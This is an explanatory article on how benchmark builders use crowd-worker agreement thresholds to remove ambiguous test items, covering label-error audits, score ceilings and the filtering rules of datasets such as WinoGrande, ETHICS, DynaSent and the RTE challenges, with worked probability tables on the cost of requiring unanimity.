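# Removing ambiguous test items by crowd-worker agreement, and what it costs to require unanimity

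## What makes a test item ambiguous, and what harm does it do?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to measure how well a machine-learning model does a task, such as recognising objects in photographs or drawing conclusions from a text. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Moritz Hardt, the editors describe benchmarks as "standardized tests" for AI. Like school tests, they sometimes contain questions that have no single right answer. To keep such questions out, builders often show each candidate question to several crowd workers, who are paid by the task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and usually have no specialist training. Each worker answers alone, and the builders drop the questions on which the workers disagree. Many builders go further and keep a question only if every worker gives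 the same answer. This stricter rule should leave fewer ambiguous questions in the test, but it also removes more good ones.

An item is one question, image or text passage, together with its answer options. The test's builders record one answer to each item as correct, and this is called the gold label. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the gold label. Accuracy does not depend on the model's reasons, so a sensible answer that differs from the gold label scores zero, the same as a wrong guess.

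Developers train a model on one set of labelled examples, the training data, and evaluate it on a held-back set, the test data. A doubtful label does less damage in training data than in test data. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) argue that when items ask which of two responses is better, a pair of nearly equal responses may still be usable for training because the noise averages out over many examples. The same pair makes a poor benchmark item because researchers treat each label as the truth when they rank models.

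### Three sources of disagreement

A test item is ambiguous when careful, competent people can defend more than one answer, and asking more of them does not settle the matter. Natural language inference, a common test of reading, asks whether a statement must be true given a context ("entailment"), must be false ("contradiction"), or could be either ("neutral"). In one item, the context describes a person at sunrise who "is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". The gold label was entailment. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 votes on this item from workers answering independently, and 50 were for entailment and 50 for neutral. Entailment is defensible because a parachute brings people down safely, and someone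 gliding under one is on the way down. But "falling to safety" implies escaping danger, and the person may be gliding for pleasure, so neutral is defensible too.

In another item from the same collection, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The gold label was again entailment, but 93 of 100 workers chose neutral, since headphones may be silent or may be playing something else. This item is clear enough, but its gold label is wrong. Builders can keep it by correcting the label, which they cannot do for the parachute item. The original five labels did not reveal this difference, because both items had three labels for entailment and two for neutral.

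People also disagree about items that are clear and correctly labelled but hard, because some people make mistakes. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has many such items. Its lead author writes in an essay on an NYU website that experts checking one another's questions gave the question writer's answer only 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the checker acknowledged or described their own mistake in a written response. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. Mistakes by experts and faulty wording can also affect the same item. One expert wrote "I made a careless mistake, indeed" about a question on quantum computation, while another found a real fault in its wording.

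Vote counts alone do not show which of these causes is behind a disagreement, but annotators' reasons can help. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 inference items and write a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. A month or more later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They stood by 89% of their own. Some labels had been slips. For example, one annotator had read a price of "5 or 6 cents" as five dollars, and withdrew the label on seeing it again. Yet after the researchers discarded every explanation that fewer than two of the other three annotators accepted, an average of 1.28 different labels per item remained. The items came from a pool that the researchers knew to be contentious, so the average does not carry over to ordinary test sets, but it is good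 evidence that some disagreement remains after careful review.

Comparing the answers of many models can also help find faulty items. Stronger models match the gold label more often than weaker ones when an item is merely hard, but tend to match it less often when the label is wrong. Land and Bikel used this difference to search seven benchmarks with the answers of 114 models. Another model, GPT-5.4, combined the opinions of several strong models and judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong gold labels. Items with no single best answer mostly ranked lower, where the signal was weaker, so this method finds ambiguous items less reliably than wrong labels.

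### The score ceiling

The harm that ambiguous items do to a score follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a share *q* of the items is ambiguous, and that on each of these careful readers divide evenly between two answers, one of which is the gold label. A perfect reader gets all the clear items right, which contributes 1 − *q* to the score. On the ambiguous items the reader has an even chance of picking the answer that the builders happened to record, which contributes *q*/2. The expected score is therefore

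(1 − *q*) + *q*/2 = 1 − *q*/2.

If 10% of the items are of this kind, a perfect reader can expect to score 95%. A wrong gold label lowers the expected score twice as much as an ambiguous item, because the perfect reader always loses the point. If a share *q* of the items are ambiguous and a further share *w* have wrong gold labels, the highest expected score is 1 − *w* − *q*/2. With 10% ambiguous items and 3% wrong labels, that is 92%.

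These are averages, and individual scores also vary by luck. In a test of 1,000 items, 100 of them ambiguous, a perfect reader will match the gold label on about 50 of the ambiguous ones, with a standard deviation of 5. Two equally perfect readers who choose independently could easily differ by seven items, or 0.7 percentage points.

For weak models this hardly matters. Take two models that answer 60% and 70% of the clear items correctly and match the gold label on half of the ambiguous ones. Their expected scores are nine points apart instead of ten, and nobody would mistake the order. If the two models answer 98% and 99% of the clear items correctly, the expected gap is 0.9 points, barely more than the luck of the ambiguous items. The make-up of a model's errors also changes as it improves:

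| Accuracy on clear items | Expected score with 10% ambiguous items | Share of errors that fall on ambiguous items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 59% | 12% |
| 90% | 86% | 36% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 85% |

A developer who reads the mistakes of the model in the bottom row will learn little about its weaknesses and may well conclude that it has none left.

By early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and some developers had stopped reporting results because the remaining errors were commonly blamed on the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked that view on GSM8K and fourteen other old benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They ran several models, inspected by hand every item that at least one model got wrong, and removed faulty items or corrected their gold labels. On most of the fifteen benchmarks,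 bad items accounted for more than half of the models' failures, but the rest were real mistakes. For example, most of the models got an item wrong in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and the coffee ends up full of ink. Cleaning can also change the order of models with similar scores near the top. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest place on GSM8K to second once the invalid items were removed.

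The formula assumes that a reader cannot tell which of two defensible answers the builders recorded, but a model sometimes can. GPQA's lead author points out in the NYU essay that flawed questions may contain predictable flaws, such as a common misconception or an obvious misprint. A model can then score above the ceiling, but the extra points mostly reflect skill at anticipating question writers' mistakes. This makes very high scores harder to interpret. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reports results on the most carefully checked part of GPQA, where the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% as of 1 September 2026. The firm no longer runs the test on new models. Scores that high suggest that most of the items are sound, but a handful of bad ones would be enough to decide the order of the top three.

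### How common bad items are

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller published the first systematic count of label errors across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Having people check every label would have been too expensive, so they used models to find likely errors. For each item, they took the probability of every possible label from a model that had not trained on that item. From these probabilities they estimated how often one class is mislabelled as another (tigers as cheetahs, for example), and so how many wrong labels each test set contained. They then flagged that many items, starting with those where the model's probabilities most strongly favoured a different label.

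Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random sample. They saw each item beside clear examples of its given label and of the label the model predicted, and said whether it showed the first, the second, both or neither. The researchers counted the given label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it. On average, 51% of the flagged items were errors, which put the average error rate across the sets at 3.3% or more. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

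"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports 2,916 errors among 50,000 items, or about 6%, in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For 1,428 of these images, a majority of workers chose the model's alternative label, which could replace the original. For 597, a majority said both labels applied, and for 293, a majority said neither did. For the other 598, no answer won a majority. More than half of the errors therefore had no single agreed label to replace the original.

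The 6% is also a lower bound. Experts later reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' 5, and found errors in 16% of the labels that the model had not flagged. From this, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the error rate is closer to 20%. They also found that some corrections were wrong even though all five workers had agreed on them.

Removing the errors left the order of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, a milder effect than one would expect from the paper's title. The order changed sharply when the researchers scored the models only on the images with a clear correction. NASNet, a large network ranked first against the original labels, fell to 29th against the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suspect that large networks had learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes. Part of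 the reversal may be an artefact, since a ResNet-50 network had proposed each corrected label and related networks would tend to agree with it. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the whole test if images with a clear correction made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

Later audits have found similar or higher rates in tests for language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-read 5,700 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty. The figure was 57% in virology, the worst subject. Restricting that subject to sound items moved the 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to first, though only three points had separated those places. Researchers are still finding mistakes in the test. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys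 Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of 1 December 2026, for which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 current models on 5,406 MMLU items.

Newer and much harder tests also contain faulty questions. A June 2026 update to FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, addressed errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). When the faulty share is that large, the ceiling can drop low enough to mislead people about models in the middle of the scale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that experts wrote to be very difficult. After they excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. That increase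 may be overstated, because the auditors looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, which left in any flawed questions on which it had happened to match the gold label.

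## How do builders turn several workers' answers into a decision to keep or drop an item?

Builders who filter by agreement try to catch ambiguous items before release, whereas audits like those of MMLU find bad items after people have already used the test to rank models. Someone writes a candidate item, or the builders take one from existing material such as customer reviews. Several workers who did not write the item then answer it blind, without seeing the author's answer or one another's, and each answer counts as a vote. The builders throw out votes from workers who seem careless or confused, compare the remaining votes with each other and usually with the author's answer, and use a rule to decide whether to keep or drop the item. The central number in the rule is the agreement threshold, the share of votes that must match for the builders to keep an item.

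The voters must be different people from the author because someone who writes a question with one reading in mind can easily overlook another. They must also vote separately. A worker who sees that two others chose "neutral" may go along with them, and the builders would then count a copied answer as independent agreement.

Builders can use workers' votes both to choose an item's gold label and to decide whether the item stays in the test. Most choose the label by majority vote. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found only three datasets whose builders instead used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each worker is and weights the votes accordingly. If builders keep every item that gets a majority, they will never drop an item that has two options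 and an odd number of voters, because one option always wins.

### Screening the workers

A worker who clicks at random will often disagree with careful workers about clear items, which leads builders to drop some of these items. They drop more good items as the agreement threshold rises, since under unanimity one careless vote is enough to remove an item.

The cheapest way to screen workers is by their record on the platform. Mechanical Turk lets builders set a minimum number of completed tasks and a minimum share of them approved. The builders of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, required 5,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate from the people who wrote its questions. But Klie and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Kummerfeld, who found no clear relation between such requirements and the quality of the work, and who objected that newcomers have to do a lot of badly paid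 work to meet them. Kummerfeld preferred qualification tests, in which workers complete a few sample tasks and the builders check their answers.

Workers who pass a test can still lose attention over several hours, so some builders also mix in items with known answers. Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022) did this in *CARETS* when they measured how well people answer questions about photographs. Each batch of 24 questions included four with known answers, and workers could not submit the batch until they had all four right, though they could go back and correct mistakes. The researchers took these four from an older collection, choosing questions on which its annotators had all agreed. This was sensible because a wrong answer to such a question almost certainly means inattention, and workers are not penalized for an unusual but defensible reading of any other question.

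Builders can also compare each worker's answers with the majority answers of the other workers. They don't need known answers for this, but they risk removing workers for the disagreement that the votes are meant to reveal.

### Choices inside the rule

The number of votes limits which thresholds are possible. With two votes, the only rule is that both must agree. With three, builders can require a majority or unanimity. With five, they can also require four out of five, which keeps an item even if one worker makes a mistake or reads it in an unusual way.

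Some builders count the author's own answer as a vote. In SNLI, a large collection of inference items, it is one of five votes. This saves paying for one vote, but the author, unlike the other voters, already knows the intended answer. Suppose an item has two equally defensible answers and each worker picks one at random. If four workers vote and the author's answer counts as the fifth vote, the author's answer wins a majority whenever at least two workers choose it, which happens 69% of the time (11 of 16 equally likely outcomes). If five workers vote instead, and the item is kept only when their majority matches the author's answer, it survives 50% of the time.

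Builders can also ignore the author's answer and let the workers' votes set the gold label. This matters most for clear items with a wrong label, such as the one about the woman wearing headphones. Builders who required a majority for the original label would drop that item, while those who accepted a majority for any answer would keep it and correct the label. Accepting any answer saves good items but also lets more ambiguous ones through. If three workers guess between two answers, all three will pick the same answer a quarter of the time, but all three will pick the author's answer only an eighth of the time.

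The last choice is whether workers may reject the item. If the form offers only the answer options, a worker who can defend two of them still has to pick one, so an ambiguous item can pass unanimously when everyone leans slightly the same way. Jimenez and colleagues therefore offered "ambiguous" as an answer to every question. If a majority of the five workers chose it, or if no answer won a majority, they counted the question against human accuracy. They used these votes only to calculate a human score, but a builder could drop items on the same basis. However, a tired worker can choose "ambiguous" to avoid a question that is merely hard.

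### Three conditions in WinoGrande

WinoGrande combines several of these choices. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (*WINOGRANDE*, 2019) modelled it on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems about what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, so "it" must be the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote about 77,000 questions of this kind, in pairs that differ by a few words, for 40 cents a pair. Three other workers then checked each question, for 3 cents each.

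A question had to meet three conditions. A majority of the three workers had to choose the correct answer. They also had to agree that one option was clearly more plausible than the other. The third condition was that a reader should not be able to solve the question by word association alone. For example, if "it" was "going so fast" and the options are a race car and a school bus, a reader can pick the race car without reading the rest of the sentence.

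The first condition is weak by itself because every question has two options, so an evenly ambiguous one would meet it half the time. The second partly makes up for this by having the workers judge ambiguity directly. The third has nothing to do with ambiguity, and the question about the race car would probably be dropped after three identical votes.

About 53,000 questions, or 68% of the candidates, passed the filter. Because the three conditions were applied together, the rejected 32% includes clear questions that were too easy to guess, and perhaps some that the checkers got wrong. It is therefore not an estimate of how often crowd workers write ambiguous questions.

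Sakaguchi and colleagues then ran an algorithm that removed questions whose answers simple classifiers could predict from statistical patterns. This left 12,282 questions, 1,767 of them in the test set. People score 94% on WinoGrande. Some of the 6% they get wrong are probably careless mistakes, but a majority rule with three voters probably also lets some ambiguous questions through.

### Different thresholds within one dataset

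Builders can use different thresholds for different parts of a dataset. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, more than 130,000 examples that test whether a model can predict widely shared moral judgements. To get clear cases rather than moral dilemmas, they told workers to avoid divisive topics, made them pass a qualification test before writing scenarios, and had other workers relabel the results. The rule for keeping an example depended on the task.

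For justice, duties and short scenarios about everyday morality, five workers relabelled each example and at least four had to agree. In a task about character, a model has to decide whether a trait such as "polite" fits a person who holds a lift door open for someone. Three workers judged ten candidate traits for each scenario, and the researchers kept a trait only if all three agreed. The researchers lost relatively little by requiring unanimity in this task because each scenario needed only five traits. They could drop a doubtful trait and keep the scenario as long as enough others remained.

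A further task is to judge which of two situations is more pleasant. Workers wrote sets of scenarios and ranked the scenarios in each set, and seven other workers compared each pair of neighbours in the ranking. The researchers kept a set if a majority agreed with the ranking on every pair. Four votes out of seven is a low threshold for one comparison, but a set has to meet it for every pair. If each of three pairs had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, the whole set would have a 73% chance.

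The longest scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes if at least 95% of those votes went to the same verdict. They counted the upvotes on every comment that gave a clear verdict, so each voter had read at least one other person's opinion before voting, and a popular early comment could attract most of the votes. A hundred such votes are weaker evidence than a hundred blind ones, though it is hard to say how much weaker. The 95% threshold may therefore be less strict than it looks when compared with four out of five.

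They also set aside about 1,000 forum posts that split opinion, with between 40% and 60% on each side, to test whether models could tell contested cases from clear ones. The models of 2020 were poor at this. The best of the three they tested scored 69% on a measure where guessing earns 50%.

Agreement also depends on who votes. The ETHICS data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When ten workers in India relabelled each short everyday scenario in the test set, their majority matched the gold label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that idioms and misunderstandings explain many of the differences. An item that passes a strict filter in one country can be less clear to readers in another.

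### Removing workers who disagree

The clearest example of screening workers against the majority is *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a test of whether a model can recognise a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. For the first round, the researchers took sentences from Yelp reviews and collected five votes on each from Mechanical Turk workers, who chose between positive, negative, no sentiment and mixed sentiment. Three matching votes gave a sentence a gold label, but a test sentence needed four, and the winning label could not be "mixed". About 11% of the training sentences in this round had no majority. The researchers kept these in the training data, where doubtful labels do less damage.

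The researchers uploaded the sentences in batches of 3,000 to 5,000. After each batch, they calculated how often each worker had agreed with the majority, removed workers who had disagreed more than 80% of the time, and bought new votes on the sentences those workers had labelled. Many sentences then had more than five votes, so the researchers kept the five from the workers with the highest agreement rates. They judged that this improved the data considerably, because many of the discarded votes looked random.

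The 80% limit is lenient. Someone who picked among four options at random would disagree with the majority about 75% of the time, so many random clickers would stay under it. Choosing the five workers who agree most with the others is much stricter and carries a greater risk of artificially inflating agreement.

Four workers called the mild criticism "Probably a little pricey for lunch" negative, and one called it mixed. Suppose that four in five workers would always read such sentences as negative, that the rest would always call them mixed, and that both readings are defensible. With five workers drawn at random, about 74% of these sentences would get at least four votes for "negative", and about 33% would be unanimous. If the builders then replaced every worker in the minority with one from the majority, all of the sentences would become unanimous, even though they would be as ambiguous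 as before.

Potts and colleagues do not know why their removed workers disagreed. They mention inattention, poor reading comprehension and misunderstanding of the task, but also "a genuinely different perspective on what examples convey". In the accompanying datasheet, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) call the selection of votes a potential source of bias because it reduces the number of perspectives represented.

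Selecting items by agreement can also inflate the human baseline, the score that people get on the test. In the first round, 614 of 1,280 workers never disagreed with the gold label, and the researchers treat this as a sign that people can score higher than 88 out of 100, the researchers' conservative estimate. But they had chosen the votes partly for agreeing with the majority, and the test sentences for having at least four matching votes, so many workers would have perfect records even if some sentences were ambiguous.

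Builders can reduce the risk by judging workers on items with known answers. Weighting votes by each worker's reliability does not avoid the risk, because the usual models also estimate reliability from agreement among workers. Klie and colleagues advise builders to find out why people disagree before filtering on agreement and, if the instructions are the cause, to improve them first.

### The 2005 entailment challenge

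Builders were already discarding disputed items in 2005, when a European research network called PASCAL held the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. Systems had to decide whether a short text implied a given statement. The organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, describe their selection process in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). The annotator who created each pair of text and statement labelled it true or false. A second judge, who saw only the text and the statement, labelled it again, and the organisers discarded the pair if the two labels differed.

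The judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. Since two people who guess will also agree quite often, the organisers reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. When two labels are used equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.5, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The maximum kappa is 1, and the organisers described 0.6 as moderate agreement.

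The organisers dropped the 20% of pairs on which the judges disagreed. They then dropped about another 13% of the original pairs because one organiser, in a light review, thought they might be controversial. Together these cuts removed about a third of the pairs and left 1,367, which implies that the organisers started with about 2,000.

Three participating teams later judged some of the surviving pairs. One team agreed with 95% of the labels in the whole test set, another with 96% in about a third of it, and the third with 91% in a sample of the development data. The teams therefore still disputed 4% to 9% of the labels they checked, even though the organisers had discarded a third of their candidates. This hardly mattered in 2005, when most systems scored between 50% and 60% and random guessing would score 50%.

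The organisers also prevented some disagreements by telling judges to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. For example, one text described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the statement was that the cardinal died in 1993. A strict reader could object that he might have been wounded and died the following year, but under this instruction the label was "true". Without it, two careful judges could easily have disagreed, and the organisers would have discarded a usable pair.

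By the third challenge, the organisers were using three judges. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) report in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that they removed 19.2% of the pairs from the test set because the judges disagreed. In these pairs, the statement was usually more specific than the text, or presented as fact something the text gave only as someone's opinion. They then discarded 9.4% of the remaining pairs that seemed controversial, too difficult or too similar to others, for a total of about 27%.

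Pairs of judges from that group agreed 87.8% of the time on average, so a two-judge rule would have removed only about 12% of items for disagreement. Requiring a third judge to agree removed more items, even though the judges agreed more often than in 2005.

The rules compare as follows. The threshold is the smallest share of votes that lets an item through.

| Dataset | Who votes | Threshold | Other conditions |
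| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment challenge, 2005 | The author and one blind judge | 100% | An organiser removes pairs that seem controversial |
| Entailment challenge, 2007 | Three annotators | 100% | Organisers remove pairs that seem controversial, too difficult or too similar |
| WinoGrande | Three workers | 67%, for the correct answer | Workers agree that the options are unambiguous, and word association does not give the answer away |
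| ETHICS: justice, duties, short everyday scenarios | Five workers | 80% | None |
| ETHICS: character traits | Three workers | 100% | None |
| ETHICS: pleasantness rankings | Seven workers per pair | 57% | Every neighbouring pair in the set must pass |
| ETHICS: long forum posts | Forum users, not blind | 95% | At least 100 votes |
| DynaSent: gold label | Five workers with high agreement rates | 60% | None |
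| DynaSent: test sentences | Five workers with high agreement rates | 80% | The winning label is positive, negative or neutral |

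## Why require unanimity when a majority already gives an answer?

A majority vote identifies the more popular answer, but doesn't show whether the item is clear. Unanimity is better evidence of clarity. Some ambiguous items still get through because all the workers happen to choose the same answer, but this happens less often when more workers vote on each item.

### Clear items and coin flips

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, worked out how many such items to expect. They divide items into clear ones, which everyone answers the same way, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect flips a coin. The coins may have different biases. An item can be hard because it is ambiguous or because the annotators do not know the answer. In this model, any disagreement proves that an item is hard, but annotators can also agree on a hard item because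 their coins happen to land the same way.

Let *p* be the probability that all the annotators agree on a hard item. With two options and *k* annotators who flip fair coins,

*p* = 2 × (½)ᵏ = (½)ᵏ⁻¹

which is 1/2 for two annotators and 1/16 for five. Suppose two annotators disagree on 100 of 1,000 items. They should agree on about as many hard items as they disagree on, so about 100 of the 900 agreed items, or 11%, are probably hard.

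The researchers wanted a cautious figure as well as a best guess. They define the noise level, the proportion of hard items left among the agreed ones, as

γ = (*t*₀ − *d*) / (*n* − *d*)

where *n* is the number of items and *d* the number on which the annotators disagreed. The remaining term, *t*₀, is a deliberately high estimate of the total number of hard items, set so that there is less than a 5% chance that the true total is higher. To calculate it, they assume that every possible total is equally likely beforehand and then update on the observed disagreements with Bayes' rule. In the example, γ comes to 13.8%.

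Kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, is 0.8 in this example, and most researchers at the time would have accepted the whole dataset. Now suppose that five annotators label 1,000 items and all agree on 660 of them. Kappa would probably be about 0.64, a little below the usual cut-off of 0.67, and many researchers would have thrown the dataset away. But at most 5% of those 660 items are hard, with the same 95% confidence. Two annotators could disagree on only 33 of 1,000 items to reach that level. Real projects have more disagreements than this. In a 1998 study of how writers use phrases such as "the house", two annotators disagreed on 121 of 992 phrases, which gives a noise level of 15% for the rest.

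Beigman Klebanov and Beigman therefore proposed that builders test models only on agreed items and publish the noise level with the test. Readers could then ignore any gap between two models small enough to be luck. With 125 hard items among 900, two models equally good on the clear items could differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points. That bound is very cautious; the usual normal approximation gives about 16 answers, or 1.8 points.

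### Coin flips in a published test

The same researchers then looked for hard items in the test data of the 2005 entailment challenge. In *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010) collected 20 votes on each of the 800 items from 441 Mechanical Turk workers, for a total of $80. They then randomly split each item's votes into two sets of ten.

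The researchers found that three groups of items fitted the workers' votes well. Workers answered "true" 89% of the time on 298 items, 20% on 343, and 55%, close to a coin flip, on the other 159, a fifth of the test. The same three groups also fitted the second set of votes. If every item were clear and workers only made occasional mistakes, two groups should have been enough, one with mostly "true" votes and one with mostly "false" votes. But two groups did not fit the data, even when the researchers allowed some workers to be better than others. A version with only 110 items in the near-even group still fitted, but one with 100 did not.

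This is a surprisingly large number for items that had already passed the organisers' own filter. Some of the 159 items may have been hard only for the workers, whose instructions required the text to imply every part of the statement. The organisers had told the judges to accept very probable inferences. For example, one text described Saudi Arabia as the world's biggest oil producer, and the statement called it the biggest exporter. The judges labelled the statement "true", but a worker could reasonably object that a country may use much of its own oil.

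Some evidence also suggests that experts find many of these items hard. If experts could only guess on 110 of the 800 items, a new expert would disagree with the gold label on about 55 of them and match 93% of the labels overall. The three teams that rechecked parts of the challenge's data in 2005 matched between 91% and 96% of the labels.

The 2010 votes also showed a weakness in the original model. Workers gave the wrong answer to clear items 10% to 20% of the time, so a dissenting vote may be a careless mistake and does not prove that the item is ambiguous.

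### How much ambiguity gets through

This example uses 1,000 hypothetical items with two options each and ignores careless votes for now. Workers always agree on 800 of the items and split evenly on the other 200. For each rule, the table gives the number of ambiguous items that survive and the residual ambiguity, which is their share of all surviving items. The last two columns repeat the calculation with workers split 70/30 on the 200 ambiguous items.

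| Rule | Evenly split items that survive | Residual ambiguity | 70–30 items that survive | Residual ambiguity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of three | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| Both of two | 100 | 11.1% | 116 | 12.7% |
| All of three | 50 | 5.9% | 74 | 8.5% |
| At least four of five | 75 | 8.6% | 112 | 12.3% |
| All of five | about 12 | 1.5% | 34 | 4.1% |
| All of ten | fewer than 1 | 0.05% | about 6 | 0.7% |

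When three workers choose between two answers, there is always a majority, so requiring a majority removes no items. Requiring all three to agree keeps a quarter of the items on which workers in general are evenly split, and each additional vote halves that share. Under the score-ceiling formula, a perfect reader could expect to score 90% on the unfiltered test, 97% if three workers must agree on each item, and 99.2% if five must.

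Accepting items on which at least four of five workers agree lets through six times as many evenly split items as requiring all five to agree, because any one of the five workers can be the dissenter. It even lets through more of them than requiring three out of three. Builders who pay for five votes per item and allow one dissent therefore end up with a more ambiguous test than builders who pay for three and allow none, though they also keep more clear items.

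Items with a 70–30 split are much harder to filter out. They pass a unanimous vote of three workers 37% of the time and of five workers 17% of the time, compared with 25% and 6% for evenly split items. Each one that passes does less harm, since most careful readers will choose the gold label anyway. But so many more pass that, even after requiring five workers to agree, they lower a perfect reader's score by about 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for evenly split items.

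### Why test items get the stricter rule

Dataset builders often apply a stricter rule to test items than to training items, as in DynaSent. One reason is that training sets are usually much larger, so buying extra votes for every item costs more. The other is that a doubtful training label matters only if the model learns something wrong from it.

Hard items in the training data can make a model get clear test items wrong, depending on the learning algorithm. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) compared how many such errors two algorithms would make. Both algorithms separate two classes of items with a dividing line.

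One algorithm chooses the line that makes the fewest mistakes on the training items. It does worst when a band of hard items lies close to the correct line. Because the labels of these items are coin flips, one label will outnumber the other by chance, and this surplus grows with √*N* in a training set of *N* items. The algorithm may then move the line to the far side of the band and misclassify the clear items in between. But this reduces total mistakes only if those clear items are fewer than the surplus, so the share of clear items at risk shrinks as 1/√*N*. With 10,000 training items, 15% of them hard, the researchers could not rule out the algorithm misclassifying about 1% of clear items. With a million, the same scaling gives about 0.1%.

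Finding the best line takes too much computation on large datasets, so practitioners use faster substitutes. The voted perceptron, which was popular in language processing at the time, goes through the training items one by one and shifts its line after each mistake. It then classifies a new item by a vote among all the lines it has used. Hard items far from the correct line keep pulling it out of place, and their number grows in proportion to the dataset. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, a simplified version of the algorithm misclassifies a constant share of clear items however much data it gets. They advised builders to remove hard items from training data too where they can.

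Beigman Klebanov and Beigman later measured the effect on real data in *Difficult Cases* (2014), using the votes of 20 annotators on whether a word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier one. A linear classifier trained only on clear cases got 78.1% of the clear test cases right. Adding contested cases to the training data caused a small drop, to 76.4%, but slightly raised accuracy on contested test cases, from 64.3% to 65.4%. Both studies concern simple linear classifiers, and their results may not carry over to large neural networks.

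The case for strictness is much stronger for test data. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that builders should validate test examples thoroughly enough to remove the wrong ones and handle the ambiguous ones properly. They distinguish careless labels, unclear instructions and legitimate disagreement about what a text means. Builders can largely fix careless labels by collecting several votes per item, and unclear instructions by running a pilot first. Their example of legitimate disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some people, including regulators, have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

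Items like this can make a model look better than people. A person answers with their own reading, while a model can learn from the training data which reading annotators usually prefer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items have a 70–30 split and the gold label is always the more popular answer. People who answer every item carefully will average 94%, while a model that has learned to predict the popular answer can score 100%. Its developers might then report superhuman reading ability, though the extra six points come from predicting which answer is more popular. Bowman and Dahl cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found significant ambiguity in 20% of the examples they examined from several entailment datasets, so 200 in 1,000 is realistic.

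They do not prescribe an agreement threshold. The simplest treatment they describe is to discard ambiguous items along with mislabelled ones. But they also want tests to be much larger or much harder, because good models differ by small margins. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but builders need about a hundred times as many items to detect the smaller gain, and a strict filter leaves them with fewer.

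### When votes are not independent

All these figures assume that workers vote independently, so that each new vote is another chance for someone to dissent on an ambiguous item. Even if workers never communicate, their votes may still not be independent if they tend to interpret items the same way or share a gap in their knowledge.

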